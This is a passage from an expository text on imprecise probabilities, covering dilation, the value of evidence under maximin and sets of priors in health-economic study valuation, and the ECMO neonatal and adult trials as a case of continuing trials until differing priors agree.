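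On this account, learning the urn does not destroy any knowledge. The agent never knew how probable black was given urn X, but the coin toss had averaged out this ignorance. Bradley's *Dilation and Informativeness* (2022) examines several ways to measure how informative a set of probabilities is, and rejects the charge that dilation leaves agents less informed. This is a good answer to White, but it doesn't help the maximin agent, who still loses a bet worth 1 by learning the urn.

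### Deferring to an informed self

In *Trust the Evidence*, Molinari (2023) accepts that agents with credal sets may pay to avoid evidence, but looks for another sense in which they value it. On this view, agents value evidence if they defer to the opinions they would have after learning it, as people defer to a doctor. Molinari's agents defer about bets rather than adopting their informed self's range for each proposition, which would bring back White's problem.

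A bet is desirable, in the sense used here, if it has a positive expected value under every member of the set. Under Molinari's main principle, Strong Total Trust, an agent who supposes that their informed self finds a bet desirable must also find it desirable on that supposition. A weaker version requires only that the agent not find the other side of the bet desirable on that supposition. Molinari proves that agents satisfy both principles if they update in the usual way and every member of their set gives each possibility positive probability. This is because, if the informed self would find a bet desirable after certain results, the bet has a positive expected value under every member given any one of those results, and therefore also given that one of them occurs.

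This principle requires very little in the urn case. The informed self never finds it desirable to take the bet or to avoid it, so the agent has no definite opinion to defer to. But Molinari also gives an equivalent version of the principle that suggests what to do. Suppose a closed box contains the option that the informed self definitely prefers, if there is one, and otherwise a default option. The agent must then prefer the box to the default whenever there is a chance that they differ. If the default is to bet on black, the box always contains that bet, which is worth 1 before the agent learns which urn it is.

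An agent could therefore look at the evidence and change their earlier choice only if every member of the set then favours the change. In a choice between two options, no member expects this policy to do worse than not looking. Maximality and E-admissibility permit the policy but do not require it, and maximin forbids it in the urn case. There, the policy has the same effect as Grünwald and Halpern's advice to ignore the evidence, but it still lets the agent respond to evidence that leads every member to favour a change. Molinari's result covers only choices between two options, and whether it extends to larger menus is an open question.

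### Which evidence to collect first

Dilation is a serious problem for the simplest version of the idea that indeterminacy calls for more sampling. If the agent aimed to narrow the range for black, they would have to refuse to learn which urn was used, because learning this widens the range from a single point to the whole interval. The initial width of 0 would also be a sign that there was nothing left to find out, although the agent knows nothing about the contents of either urn.

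Suppose the agent can also look inside the urns. The bet is worth taking only on an urn with at least three black marbles. If the agent knows the contents of the urns and which one the coin picked, the opportunity to bet is worth 1.5 when one urn holds all the black marbles, 1.3 when they are split nine to one, 1.1 when they are split eight to two, and 1 when the split is more even. The value of each piece of free evidence, compared with betting blind, is as follows.

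| Evidence | Value if every split is equally likely | Value under maximin |
|---|---|---|
| Which urn the coin picked | 0 | −1 |
| Contents of both urns | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.16 | 0 |

A precise Bayesian with the uniform prior would pay nothing to learn only which urn the coin picked or only what the urns contain, but would pay up to 0.16 to learn both. The maximin agent would pay to avoid learning only which urn the coin picked. Once it has seen inside the urns, it has no reason to avoid learning this, because every member of the set then agrees on the probability of black in each urn. It should therefore look inside the urns before finding out which one the coin picked.

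A few draws from urn X may be enough to ensure that the agent loses nothing by learning which urn the final marble comes from. Suppose the agent draws from X six times with replacement and gets three black marbles. Under Walley's model with s = 2, the probability of black from X then lies between 0.375 and 0.625. Learning the urn would still dilate the probability that the final marble is black from 0.5 to that range, but the bet is worth taking at any probability above 0.25, so the agent would bet whether or not it learned the urn.

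Stewart and Nielsen, in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, note that writers on dilation often contrast this short-run effect with the way different priors come to agree in the long run. Both can happen in a single inquiry. When an agent learns which urn is in use, the range for black widens to 0 to 1. The agent can then narrow it by drawing from that urn, provided that the set leaves out the priors that respond least to evidence. So whether it is safe to learn the urn depends on whether the agent can expect to make enough draws before having to bet.

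## A treatment decision: what a study is worth under a set of priors

Clinical trials are expensive, and patients may have to wait for the results, so a public health payer has to decide whether more evidence is worth collecting, often when it knows little about the treatment. Vervaart (2024), in *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data*, counts 229 appraisals of new cancer drugs between 2011 and 2022 by NICE, the body that assesses treatments for Britain's National Health Service. In 158 of them, fewer than half of the trial's patients had died, so the assessors had to extrapolate how long the rest would live. There is often more than one reasonable way to do this, which can leave the payer with several defensible priors.

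### Perfect information and sample information

Health economists combine a treatment's benefits and costs into one measure, net benefit. *Value-adaptive clinical trial designs for efficient delivery of publicly funded trials* (Flight, Brennan and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the health gained, in quality-adjusted life years, multiplied by the most the payer will spend on one such year, minus the cost of the treatment. A payer with a single prior chooses the treatment with the highest expected net benefit.

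The expected value of perfect information is the amount by which expected net benefit would rise if the payer could learn the truth before choosing. If θ stands for the unknown facts and NB(a, θ) for the net benefit of treatment a, it equals

E[maxₐ NB(a, θ)] − maxₐ E[NB(a, θ)].

This is the gap in Good's theorem between the average of maximums and the maximum average. A real study yields only some data, Y, and the expected value of sample information is

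E[maxₐ E(NB(a, θ) | Y)] − maxₐ E[NB(a, θ)].

To estimate it, analysts simulate many possible results, work out which treatment the payer would choose after each one, and average the gains.

No study can be worth more than perfect information. *Recommendations for the use of early cost-effectiveness analysis* points out that a study may not be worth buying even if it costs less than that. *Cost-Effectiveness of Metoclopramide, Paracetamol, and Ceftriaxone for the Prevention of Infections* compares eight ways of treating elderly stroke patients and values perfect information at €8,959 per person. A further study would be worth between €1,697 and €7,549, depending on its size. Each extra patient in a trial adds less than the one before, so Flight and colleagues set the best size at the point where the cost of one more patient equals the expected benefit of adding that patient.

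These values are per patient, so the payer must multiply them by the number of future patients whose treatment depends on the decision. Vervaart notes that analysts usually count patients over the next 5 to 15 years and give less weight to later ones. The payer then subtracts the cost of the study. If it withholds the treatment until the results are in, it must also subtract the health that patients lose by waiting.

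### A treatment the payer can decline

Now suppose the payer has a range of priors, which put the probability p that a new treatment works between 0.3 and 0.6. The treatment is worth 1 if it works and −1 if it doesn't, and declining it is worth 0. With perfect information, the payer would accept the treatment only if it works, for an expected value of p.

| | Treating now | Best choice now | With perfect information | Value of the information |
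|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.3 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| p = 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| p = 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Lowest value over the range (maximin) | −0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The ordinary value, calculated for each prior in the first three rows, ranges from 0.3 to 0.5. It peaks at p = 0.5, where treating and declining are tied. An analyst who checked only the two ends of the range of priors would miss this peak.

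The last row gives Iskandar's other quantity, the value under a decision rule, which here is maximin. The payer compares the best worst case it can secure if it has the information to the best it can secure if it doesn't. E-admissibility and maximality give no such figure unless the payer adds a way to choose among the plans they permit.

The maximin value here equals the lowest ordinary value. The payer can safely decline, which is worth 0 under every prior. The worst case for the study is p = 0.3, where the treatment probably doesn't work and the study would probably just confirm the decision to decline.

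An imperfect study is worth less than a perfect one. If its result is correct 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the treatment works, its ordinary value is 0.1 at p = 0.3, 0.3 at p = 0.5 and 0.2 at p = 0.6. Its maximin value is 0.1.

### Two opposite treatments

Maximin can also give a study a value above the whole ordinary range. Suppose a disease has two possible causes, and each needs a different treatment. The right treatment gains 1, the wrong one loses 1, and the payer must choose one treatment. The probability p of the first cause lies between 0.3 and 0.7.

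Perfect information guarantees a gain of 1. Without it, the better treatment is worth 0.4 at either end of the range (p = 0.3 or p = 0.7) and 0 at p = 0.5, so the ordinary value of the information is between 0.6 and 1. Under maximin, the payer judges each treatment by its worst case, which is −0.4 for both the first (at p = 0.3) and the second (at p = 0.7). Perfect information is therefore worth 1 − (−0.4) = 1.4.

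The figure is so high because maximin uses a different prior for each treatment. At any given p, if one treatment has a negative expected value, the other has a positive one, so an ordinary calculation, which uses the same p for both, never puts the payer's starting position below 0. The maximin payer would pay 1.3 for a study worth at most 1 under any prior in the set.

If the payer may toss a fair coin to choose the treatment, the expected value is 0 whatever p is, just as a coin toss between bets f and g guaranteed 0.5 in the example from Schervish and colleagues. The maximin value of perfect information then drops from 1.4 to 1. Iskandar shows that this value never exceeds the top of the ordinary range when such mixtures are allowed, but leaves them out of the main analysis because health services often cannot choose treatments at random. However, a payer with many patients could give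 each treatment to half of them, which has the same expected value per patient as the coin toss. The extra 0.4 therefore seems to come from excluding mixtures, and is a poor reason to spend more on research.

### Twelve priors for a chemotherapy decision

Iskandar applies both calculations to a standard test model in health economics. The payer chooses between standard care for the side effects of chemotherapy and a more expensive treatment that makes patients less likely to be hospitalised for them. The payer will spend up to £20,000 for a year of life in full health.

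There are three ways to set the model's prior for the new treatment's effect: use the trial alone, pool several sources, or take a conservative view that gives the evidence less weight. There are also two sources for how often patients go into hospital under standard care, and two for how often they die there. Combining these choices gives 12 priors, and the credal set contains them and all their weighted averages.

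| Prior | Better treatment | Value of perfect information per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the 12 (trial alone) | new | £84 |
| Reference prior (pooled evidence) | new | £329 |
| Highest of the 12 (pooled evidence, other sources) | standard, nearly tied | £349 |
| Highest weighted average | tied | £514 |

Under the reference prior, the new treatment is better by about £150 per patient. The priors that use the trial alone also favour it, but the conservative ones favour standard care, so the evidence does not settle the choice of treatment or the value of further research. The maximin value of perfect information is about £189, which falls between the two ends of the ordinary range.

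The weighted average that gives a value of £514 puts 37 per cent of the weight on a prior that favours the new treatment and 63 per cent on one that favours standard care. Someone confident in either treatment sees little need for a study, but someone torn between the two views could easily choose the wrong treatment. The same is true of the two opposite treatments, where the information is worth 0.6 at p = 0.3 or p = 0.7, but 1 to someone who thinks these two priors are equally likely to be right.

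Iskandar proves that the value of perfect information under a weighted average of priors is at least as high as the average, with the same weights, of its values under each prior. This helps the precise Bayesian, because a payer who can put weights on the priors will find, by an ordinary calculation, that doubt about which prior to trust can be a reason to do more research.

For perfect information, the lowest ordinary value always belongs to one of the listed priors, so Iskandar needed to search the averages only for the highest value. This shortcut can fail for a real study. In an example from the paper, put here in medical terms, a disease has two equally common types, and some patients have a hidden risk factor. Treatment gains 1 for type A and 3 for type B if the factor is absent, but loses 2 for type A and 1 for type B if it is present. A study would reveal the patient's type but not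 the risk factor. If the factor is certainly absent, the payer should treat everyone, and if it is certainly present, the payer should treat no one, so the study is worth nothing in either case. But if the factor has a probability of 4/7, treating type B gains 5/7 on average and treating type A loses 5/7. The study is then worth about 0.36 because it lets the payer treat only type B. So two people with opposite, extreme opinions could agree that a study is useless even though it would be quite valuable to someone in between.

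### When the price falls inside the range

Suppose a chemotherapy study would cost £2.5 million and the decision affects 10,000 future patients, after giving less weight to later ones, so the study costs £250 per patient. Perfect information would be worth this price under the reference prior but not under every prior in the set. It would be worth buying at £50 per patient under all of them and at £800 under none.

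The *Plain-language glossary for practitioners*, which accompanies a paper on this method, calls a study "robustly worthwhile" if its value exceeds its cost under every admissible prior, and "assumption-dependent" if this is true under some admissible priors but not others. At £250, the payer should use the second description and say which assumptions matter. Much depends on how the payer interprets the evidence about the treatment's effect. If the payer uses only the trial evidence, the new treatment is so unlikely to be a costly mistake that perfect information is worth as little as £84.

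The payer might then try to weight the priors. *Accounting for uncertainty in health economic decision models by using model averaging* recommends weighting rival models by how well they fit the data, but adds that this works only for uncertainties that data can test. The method does not cover judgements such as which studies are most appropriate to use, and the chemotherapy priors differ partly on that question. Iskandar also recommends a weighted average when someone can defend the weights.

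A payer without defensible weights can still use a decision rule to decide. Under maximin, it would refuse to pay £250, because perfect information is worth only £189 to it, but would pay £150. Reporting that the result depends on the assumptions is more informative than either answer, but leaves the payer without a decision. Iskandar advises choosing the rule before seeing any results, so that nobody can pick one to get the answer they want.

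The payer also has to decide whether the set includes averages of the 12 original priors. At £400 per patient, perfect information is too expensive under all 12 priors but not under some of their averages. The verdict is therefore "not worthwhile" if the payer treats the priors as separate scenarios, and "assumption-dependent" if their averages count too. Excluding the averages seems odd, since an average is a reasonable opinion for someone unsure which scenario is right, but the payer should state which choice it made.

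These prices are for perfect information, which no trial provides. Under the reference prior, a trial with 20 patients in each arm is worth about £97 per future patient, one with 150 in each arm £243, and one with 2,000 in each arm £320. So even under the reference prior, the trial with 150 in each arm is not quite worth £250, although perfect information would be. The largest trial is worth between £78 and £339 across the 12 priors, and including the averages could widen that range.

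### Information with a negative value

So far, the value of the information has never been negative. Iskandar proves that this holds under maximin if the payer can choose a complete plan in advance, including a plan to use the same treatment whatever the study finds. If the payer must let the result change its choice, the value can be negative.

Iskandar argues that payers are normally safe because they are free not to act on inconclusive evidence. But a payer that reapplies maximin after seeing the results may no longer want to ignore them, like Bradley and Steele's agent once it knew the urn. The payer would be safer if it wrote down before the trial what it would do after each result, and stuck to it.

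*Value of Partial Information*, a University of Sussex working paper by the economists Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025), shows that information can also have a negative value for some attitudes to ambiguity. Their model, which does not use maximin, assigns probability to groups of possibilities without always dividing it within a group. For Ellsberg's urn, red gets 1/3 and "blue or yellow" gets 2/3 as a single block. How much an agent values a block depends on the agent's attitude to unknown odds. Let v be the value of a prize of 1 when the agent knows nothing about the chance of winning it. A neutral agent has v = 0.5, and an agent who dislikes unknown odds has a lower v.

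In their example, the agent wins 1 for correctly guessing which of two equally likely urns is in use. Urn I holds six green balls, three blue and one of unknown colour, while Urn II holds two green, five blue and three of unknown colour. The agent may first see a ball from the urn in use. At v = 0.25, seeing the ball raises the value of the guess from 0.5 to about 0.6.

Eichberger and Pasichnichenko then add ten balls whose colour and urn the agent doesn't know. Before the draw, a third of the probability could belong to either urn. After the draw, this share grows to about 60 per cent whichever colour appears, which is a case of dilation. Their formulas give the draw a negative value when v is below about 0.22. At v = 0.1, the value of the guess drops from about 0.37 to 0.33, so the agent would refuse to look even for free. A neutral agent would still gain about 0.08 by looking.

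The result depends on the agent's updating rule as well as its attitude to unknown odds. The calculation uses a cautious rule that allows for every way the unknown balls could be coloured and placed. Under a simpler rule that counts only the balls whose colour is known, the draw would have positive value even for an agent that strongly dislikes unknown odds.

Some people turn down information in such cases. *Testing negative value of information and ambiguity aversion* (Kops and Pasichnichenko, 2023) found that information can have negative value to people when it stops them from hedging against unknown odds. People who disliked unknown odds more also tended to value the information less. This evidence about how people behave does not show that a health payer would be right to refuse a free study.

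### What a wider range does to the value of a study

A wide credal set does not by itself make a study worth doing. Widening the range of p raises the maximin value of perfect information in one of the two small cases and lowers it in the other.

| Decision | Range of p | Ordinary value | Maximin value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat or decline | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Treat or decline | 0 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 |
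| Two opposite treatments | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.6 to 1 | 1.4 |
| Two opposite treatments | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 2 |

In the first decision, the wider range includes a prior under which the treatment is certain to fail, so there is nothing to learn. In the second, the wider range makes the worst case of each treatment worse, so the maximin payer would pay more to avoid choosing without the study's results. In both decisions, widening the range lowers the study's smallest ordinary value to 0, so under at least one prior even a cheap study is not worth buying.

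A study can also be worth nothing when the range of probabilities is as wide as possible. Suppose a treatment is free and harmless, with a gain of 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. Even if p could be anything from 0 to 1, the payer loses nothing by treating everyone, so no study could improve on that choice.

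## The trials of ECMO in newborns: sampling until different priors agree

In the 1980s, doctors who cared for newborns with failing lungs disagreed about whether a promising new treatment needed another trial. The babies had persistent pulmonary hypertension, in which too little blood flows through the lungs to pick up enough oxygen. About 80 per cent of babies with severe cases died under conventional treatment, which relied on a ventilator. The new treatment, extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), does the work of the lungs outside the body. A tube draws blood from a vein, a membrane adds oxygen, and the machine warms the blood and returns it to the aorta, giving the lungs several days to recover (Ware 1989, *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*). But ECMO requires surgery and drugs that prevent clotting, and doctors worried that it would cause bleeding in the brain.

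### The first trial

The surgeon Robert Bartlett and his team at the University of Michigan expected most babies to live with ECMO and most to die without it. *Evidence and Ethics in Medicine* (Worrall, 2008) reports that they believed only a randomised trial would persuade other doctors, but were uneasy about giving babies a treatment they thought was worse. *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* (Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues, 1985) describes their compromise, called "play the winner". It works like drawing balls from an urn that starts with one ball for each treatment. Each baby gets the treatment on a ball drawn at random, and the ball goes back. The urn then gains a ball for the same treatment if the baby lives, or for the other treatment if the baby dies.

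The first baby drew ECMO and lived. The second drew conventional treatment and died, so the urn then held three ECMO balls and one conventional ball. The next eight babies all drew ECMO and lived. The team then gave ECMO to two more babies, who also lived. All 11 babies who received ECMO survived, and the one baby who received conventional treatment died.

This method protects patients but yields less information. If every baby given ECMO lives and every baby given conventional treatment dies, the urn assigns on average only two of the first ten babies to conventional treatment. The single control patient was also the sickest baby in the trial, and one of the 11 survivors had a brain haemorrhage that left severe disabilities. Alongside these results, the journal published a report from another hospital, where all 15 babies had survived with a modified form of ventilation. If a doctor started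 with a uniform prior for each treatment's survival rate and considered all these babies comparable, the expected survival rate would be 12/13, or 0.92, with ECMO and 16/18, or 0.89, with a ventilator. The doctor could reasonably have preferred the ventilator because it was less invasive.

### The second trial

Ware, a statistician at Harvard, and his medical colleagues at two Boston hospitals decided that this evidence did not justify routine use of ECMO. Their own records for 1982 and 1983 showed that 11 of 13 severely ill babies had died under conventional treatment. They designed a two-phase trial. In the first phase, they would randomly assign babies to ECMO or conventional treatment, in balanced blocks of four, until four babies had died in either group. In the second phase, every baby would get the treatment with fewer deaths, until that group also had four deaths or enough survivors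 to show that its treatment was better.

| | Survived with ECMO | Survived with conventional treatment |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 11 of 11 | 0 of 1 |
| Second trial, random phase | 9 of 9 | 6 of 10 |
| Second trial, later babies | 19 of 20 | no babies |

The fourth death in the conventional group ended the random phase after 19 babies. If the two treatments were equally good, the probability of a difference at least this large would be 0.054, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The statistician Stuart Pocock therefore argued that the trial had stopped too soon to provide strong evidence. British researchers later ran a third trial, with 185 babies and a wider range of lung problems. It also ended early, because the people overseeing it judged that too many babies were dying under conventional treatment. *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation*, a review in the *Medical Journal of Australia*,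 reports that four randomised trials support using the machine in newborns.

### Was it right to randomise?

The usual ethical defence of randomisation is that nobody knows which treatment is better. Benjamin Freedman called this state equipoise and pointed out that it is easily lost, since a doctor may begin to favour one treatment after only a few results. In 1987 he proposed replacing it with clinical equipoise, which requires only that experts disagree. A doctor who favours ECMO may then enrol patients in a trial if other informed doctors favour the ventilator.

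Royall (1989), in *Comment*, replies that the second trial should not have assigned any baby to conventional treatment. Ware had used a Bayesian calculation to defend the decision to stop the trial. His prior gave a probability of one third each to ECMO being better, worse and exactly as good. After the 19 babies, the probability that ECMO was better rose to 0.89 with a uniform prior for survival under conventional treatment, and to 0.996 with a prior that expected 20 per cent of babies to survive under that treatment. Ware concluded that further randomisation would be difficult to defend. Royall applied the same two priors to the ten randomised babies from Michigan and got 0.90 and 0.9996, so Ware's reason for stopping the trial was also a reason not to begin it.

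Royall also objects to how the trial handled consent. Ware's team asked for permission only from the parents of babies assigned to ECMO, and did not tell the other parents about the trial or the alternative treatment. Bartlett's team had done the same, to spare parents a frightening choice about surgery that their baby might never have. Donald Berry, another statistician who commented on Ware's paper, calls clinical equipoise an invention for avoiding hard ethical questions, and argues that doctors should learn from comprehensive patient records instead of randomised trials.

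Royall's calculation is a strong objection to Ware's own reasoning, but it does not show that every reasonable doctor should already have agreed. It leaves out the 15 babies who survived on ventilators elsewhere, and six of the ten control babies in the second trial survived, far more than expected from past records. There was also reason to be wary of enthusiasm for new treatments in general. Worrall cites a 1977 review which found that only about half of the innovations in surgery and anaesthesia tested in randomised trials were better than standard treatment.

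### Levi's argument from begging the question

Doctors who are enthusiastic about ECMO and doctors who are sceptical of it have different priors. If a committee uses the enthusiasts' prior to decide whether to hold a trial, it may find the trial unnecessary, but that prior is part of what the sceptics dispute. In *Indeterminate Probability and Change of View*, Levi argues that, in general, the fair response to a serious challenge to a belief is to stop assuming the belief while looking into it. He thinks a precise probability is "just as opinionated" as a full belief, so it should be open to challenge in the same way. But someone who moves directly from one precise prior to another has to use one of the two disputed priors to judge the matter. To avoid begging the question, they should first move to a set that contains every prior in contention, and inquire from there.

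Levi's argument is about one person who reconsiders a prior, but it also applies to a committee. The set of priors gives the doctors a shared starting point that neither side has to regard as biased. The set need not contain every possible prior. Levi rejects including them all as a general scepticism, and wants people to suspend judgement only between the opinions seriously at issue.

A precise Bayesian can reply that nobody begs the question by updating on evidence. The enthusiast and the sceptic can each keep their own prior and update on the same results, and with enough data they will usually come to agree. This is a good answer for a doctor who has no doubts about their own prior. It does not help a committee decide whether to enrol the next baby while its members still disagree, or help a doctor who doubts their prior for a reason other than new data, such as a colleague's criticism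 of how they chose it.

### Mixing the priors

The committee could instead use the average of the two priors as its own prior. Suppose the sceptic gives a probability of 0.25 that ECMO is better and the enthusiast gives 0.75. A trial then produces a result that is six times as probable if ECMO is better as if it is not.

| Opinion | Before the trial | After the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.25 | 0.67 |
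| Enthusiast | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Average with equal weights | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Average with 80 per cent on the sceptic | 0.35 | 0.76 |

Averaging the doctors' priors also lets the trial change how much weight each doctor gets. If the weights start equal, the sceptic's falls to 32 per cent after the trial, because the sceptic had considered the result less likely. A credal set can't shift weight in this way, which was Lassiter's complaint about sets in general.

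However, if the committee plans to stop the trial at a probability of 0.8, it would stop with equal weights and continue with the other weights. The doctors would then have to agree on how seriously to take the sceptic, which may be no easier than agreeing about ECMO. Levi's set already includes all these averages, because he requires credal sets to contain every mixture of their members, but it does not favour any of them. Including the averages does not affect whether the whole set has reached 0.8, since each average's probability after the trial lies between the sceptic's and the enthusiast's, although it did affect the price of the chemotherapy study.

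### Stopping when the priors agree

Levi's argument suggests continuing a trial while some reasonable priors favour each treatment, and stopping when they all favour the same one. Kass and Greenhouse (1989), in *Comment*, report that the statistician Joseph Kadane and his colleagues were developing a rule of this kind. They would ask a group of experts for their opinions before the trial and update each opinion as results came in. As long as the experts disagreed about which treatment was better, the trial would keep the two groups balanced. Once they all agreed, every new patient would get the favoured treatment, unless it did so badly that opinions changed.

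Kass and Greenhouse would rather not poll experts, and consider randomisation justified when "a cautious reasonable skeptic" would not state a preference for either treatment. The sceptic could have a single prior and state a preference only if the probability that ECMO is better falls below one threshold or rises above another, a rule open to any precise Bayesian. Or the sceptic could be "of two minds", with one prior for each of two extreme opinions, which together form a small credal set.

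In 1995, Joel Greenhouse and Larry Wasserman applied whole classes of priors to the monitoring of trials. Brutti, De Santis and Gubbiotti (2013), in *Robust Bayesian monitoring of sequential trials*, turn this approach into an exact rule. The class they use contains every prior of the form

(1 − ε)π + εq,

where π is a base prior and q can be any distribution at all. If ε is 0.1, each member keeps 90 per cent of the base prior and puts the remaining 10 per cent on any opinion whatever. The trial stops only when the treatment has a high enough probability of working under every prior in the class.

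Brutti and colleagues use the example of a cancer drug that doctors would consider useful if it shrank tumours by more than 10 per cent. The base prior is sceptical, with an expected shrinkage of only 3 per cent. The trial stops once the probability that the drug is useful exceeds 0.8, or after 200 patients. In their simulations where the drug typically shrank tumours by about 12 per cent, wider classes of priors required considerably more patients.

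| ε | Average number of patients, checking after each one | Patients needed if the number is fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 22 |
| 0.1 | 28 | 109 |
| 0.3 | 42 | 197 |
| 0.5 | 52 | more than 200 |
| 0.9 | 74 | more than 200 |

The prior in the class that takes the most data to overturn puts all of its free share on the drug being just short of useful. If the drug is useful and ε is below 1, enough data will still make that possibility improbable, because the base prior keeps some weight. When ε is 1, the base prior has no weight, and one prior in the class gives zero probability to the drug being useful, which no amount of data can change. The rule also has no way to stop a trial early when the drug does not work, and Brutti and colleagues suggest adding one.

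Carlin and Sargent (1996), in *Robust Bayesian approaches for clinical trial monitoring*, instead start with a possible decision, such as stopping the trial, and work out which priors would lead to it given the data so far. They illustrate the method with a trial of pyrimethamine, a drug that doctors hoped would prevent a brain infection in people with AIDS. A monitoring committee can use the result without first agreeing on a set of priors. Its members only need to ask whether anyone reasonable still holds a prior under which more data would be needed.

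### Did the priors agree about ECMO?

Kass and Greenhouse tried 84 priors on the 19 randomised babies. The table below includes the six evenly balanced priors for which they give detailed results, one hostile prior, and an analysis by Walley, whose bag of marbles supplied the model. In the same paper, Walley analysed the second ECMO trial with a set of priors for each treatment's survival rate. Lee's *Imprecise Dirichlet Model* gives computer code for the example, and the last row follows from that code.

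| Analysis | Probability that ECMO is better, before the data | After the data |
|---|---|---|
| Ware, two priors | 0.33 | 0.89 and 0.996 |
| Kass and Greenhouse, balanced priors | 0.5 | 0.91 to 0.99 |
| Kass and Greenhouse, hostile prior | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Walley, s = 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.815 to 1 |

Kass and Greenhouse concluded that the evidence was "by no means overwhelming" but probably enough to stop randomising. They considered 0.67 overly conservative because it combines the hostile prior with the assumption about general survival least favourable to ECMO. They also tested a milder disagreement, about whether the prior should use the 13 earlier cases. A prior that uses them gives 0.91, one that ignores them gives 0.97, and a mixture of the two gives 0.95.

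Walley's range starts as wide as possible, but its lower end finishes above the hostile prior's 0.67. How much data it takes to shift a prior matters more here than where the prior starts. The most hostile prior in Walley's set in effect adds only two imaginary deaths with ECMO and two imaginary survivors with conventional treatment, and the real data soon outweigh these.

Whether this counts as agreement depends on what the doctors need to decide. *Using imprecise probabilities to address the questions of inference and decision* (2002) distinguishes the scientific question of which treatment is better from whether the next patient should refuse randomisation. The second question requires less evidence. Even under the hostile prior, the probability that ECMO is better is 0.67, so by Kadane's rule all the priors in the table agree. If the committee required a probability of 0.9 under every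 prior, it would need more data, because the hostile prior's 0.67, the bottom of Walley's range and Ware's lower figure are all below 0.9.

For the next baby, one can compare survival rates directly. With Walley's set of priors, the expected survival rate after the 19 babies is 0.82 to 1 with ECMO and 0.50 to 0.67 with conventional treatment, so ECMO has the higher rate under every prior. By the same calculation, random assignment in the first trial would have stopped after six babies. By then, all five babies given ECMO were alive, so the expected survival rate with ECMO was at least 5/7, or 0.71. The one baby given conventional treatment had died, so the expected rate with that treatment was at most 2/3, or 0.67.

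So a rule based on agreement does not always require more data than the doctors collected. If Walley's set fairly represented the disagreement, it supports Royall's view that the second trial should not have begun. If some doctors gave great weight to the 15 survivors on ventilators, the set was too narrow, and the second trial may have been justified.

*Using imprecise probabilities* describes a complete trial protocol based on the second question. In simulations, the protocol needed fewer patients than conventional designs and still detected real differences well, but it often selected one treatment as better when the two were equally good. The paper argues that this error is irrelevant in some circumstances. That is reasonable if the treatments are also equally safe and cost the same, since patients then lose nothing whichever one doctors pick. The error would be more serious with ECMO,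 which is expensive and invasive.

### The adult trial

A similar dispute arose over adults with acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. The EOLIA trial compared early ECMO with a ventilator in 249 patients, and those in the ventilator group could still receive ECMO as a last resort. After 60 days, 35 per cent of the early ECMO group and 46 per cent of the ventilator group had died. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), and the trial had stopped early because a positive result seemed unlikely. According to one editorial, routine early ECMO was no better than keeping it in reserve, but according to another, early ECMO probably had some benefit.

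*Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation for Severe Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome and Posterior Probability* (Goligher, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed the results with a range of priors. It described the strength of several of them by the imaginary earlier trial that would justify each one.

| Prior | Equivalent earlier trial | Probability of any benefit | Probability of at least 10 fewer deaths per 100 patients |
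|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly enthusiastic | 100 patients, 33 per cent fewer deaths | 99% | 65% |
| Moderately enthusiastic | 264 patients, 22 per cent fewer deaths | 99% | 51% |
| Minimally informative | none | 96% | 53% |
| Sceptical | 100 patients, no difference | 93% | 30% |
| Strongly sceptical | 264 patients, no difference | 88% | 13% |
| Based on earlier studies | not applicable | 99% | 79% |

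Under every prior, the probability that early ECMO saves some lives is between 88 and 99 per cent, but the probability that it saves many depends more on the prior. The size of the benefit matters because ECMO requires scarce equipment and skilled staff, and has risks. A hospital that would adopt it for any benefit has little reason to ask for another trial, but a hospital that requires at least ten fewer deaths per 100 patients still has reason to ask for one.

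The first range is also narrow partly because none of the priors made harm more likely than benefit. Even the strongly sceptical prior made them equally likely. Suppose someone had been as firmly against ECMO as the moderate enthusiast was for it, with a 95 per cent probability that it increased deaths. By a rough calculation, the results would have lowered that probability only to about 50 per cent. Goligher and colleagues think that even their strongly sceptical prior is hard to justify, because no study of that size had found ECMO to be useless. The prior against ECMO would be even harder to justify, because it would need a large study showing harm.

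With Carlin and Sargent's approach, a committee doesn't have to choose the most sceptical prior in advance. Suppose it would call for another trial if the probability of any benefit were below 80 per cent. By the same rough calculation, the probability would be that low only for a sceptic whose prior was equivalent to about 700 patients with no difference between the treatments, nearly three times as many as EOLIA enrolled. The committee can then discuss whether anything known about ECMO supports such a strong prior.

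Goligher and colleagues chose their priors after the results were public, and acknowledge that by then it was difficult to find out what doctors had believed beforehand. A committee that wants to stop a trial when different priors agree should collect doctors' opinions before the first patient is enrolled. When Goligher and colleagues wrote, the US Food and Drug Administration had guidance on Bayesian methods for trials of medical devices, but clinical researchers had been slow to adopt such methods.

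### The cost of waiting for agreement

Sampling until even the most sceptical prior favours ECMO can lead to more deaths. Four of the ten control babies in the second trial died, and with a wider set of priors, more babies would have received conventional treatment. Suppose ECMO raises a baby's chance of survival by d. If ten babies go without it for the trial, the expected loss is 10d lives. The trial also saves an expected d lives for each later baby who receives ECMO only because of the results, so on average it saves more lives than are lost if there are more than ten such babies, whatever the value of d.

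The stopping rule does not depend on this number. Under it, a trial would continue as long as the experts disagreed, whether the disease would affect five more babies or 5,000. But the value of a study depends on how many future patients there are, so disagreement alone does not justify a trial, although the results can benefit those patients by changing minds. Many doctors would also reject the calculation, because they feel bound to do what is best for the patient in front of them.

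A disagreement also does not always call for randomisation. In the second trial, five eligible babies arrived when the machines or trained staff were unavailable, and four of them received conventional treatment. Royall suggests comparing such babies, and others at hospitals without ECMO, with babies who received it. This would provide some evidence without withholding an available machine. The two groups might differ in other ways, but an imperfect comparison can still narrow a set of priors.

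### Which sceptics count?

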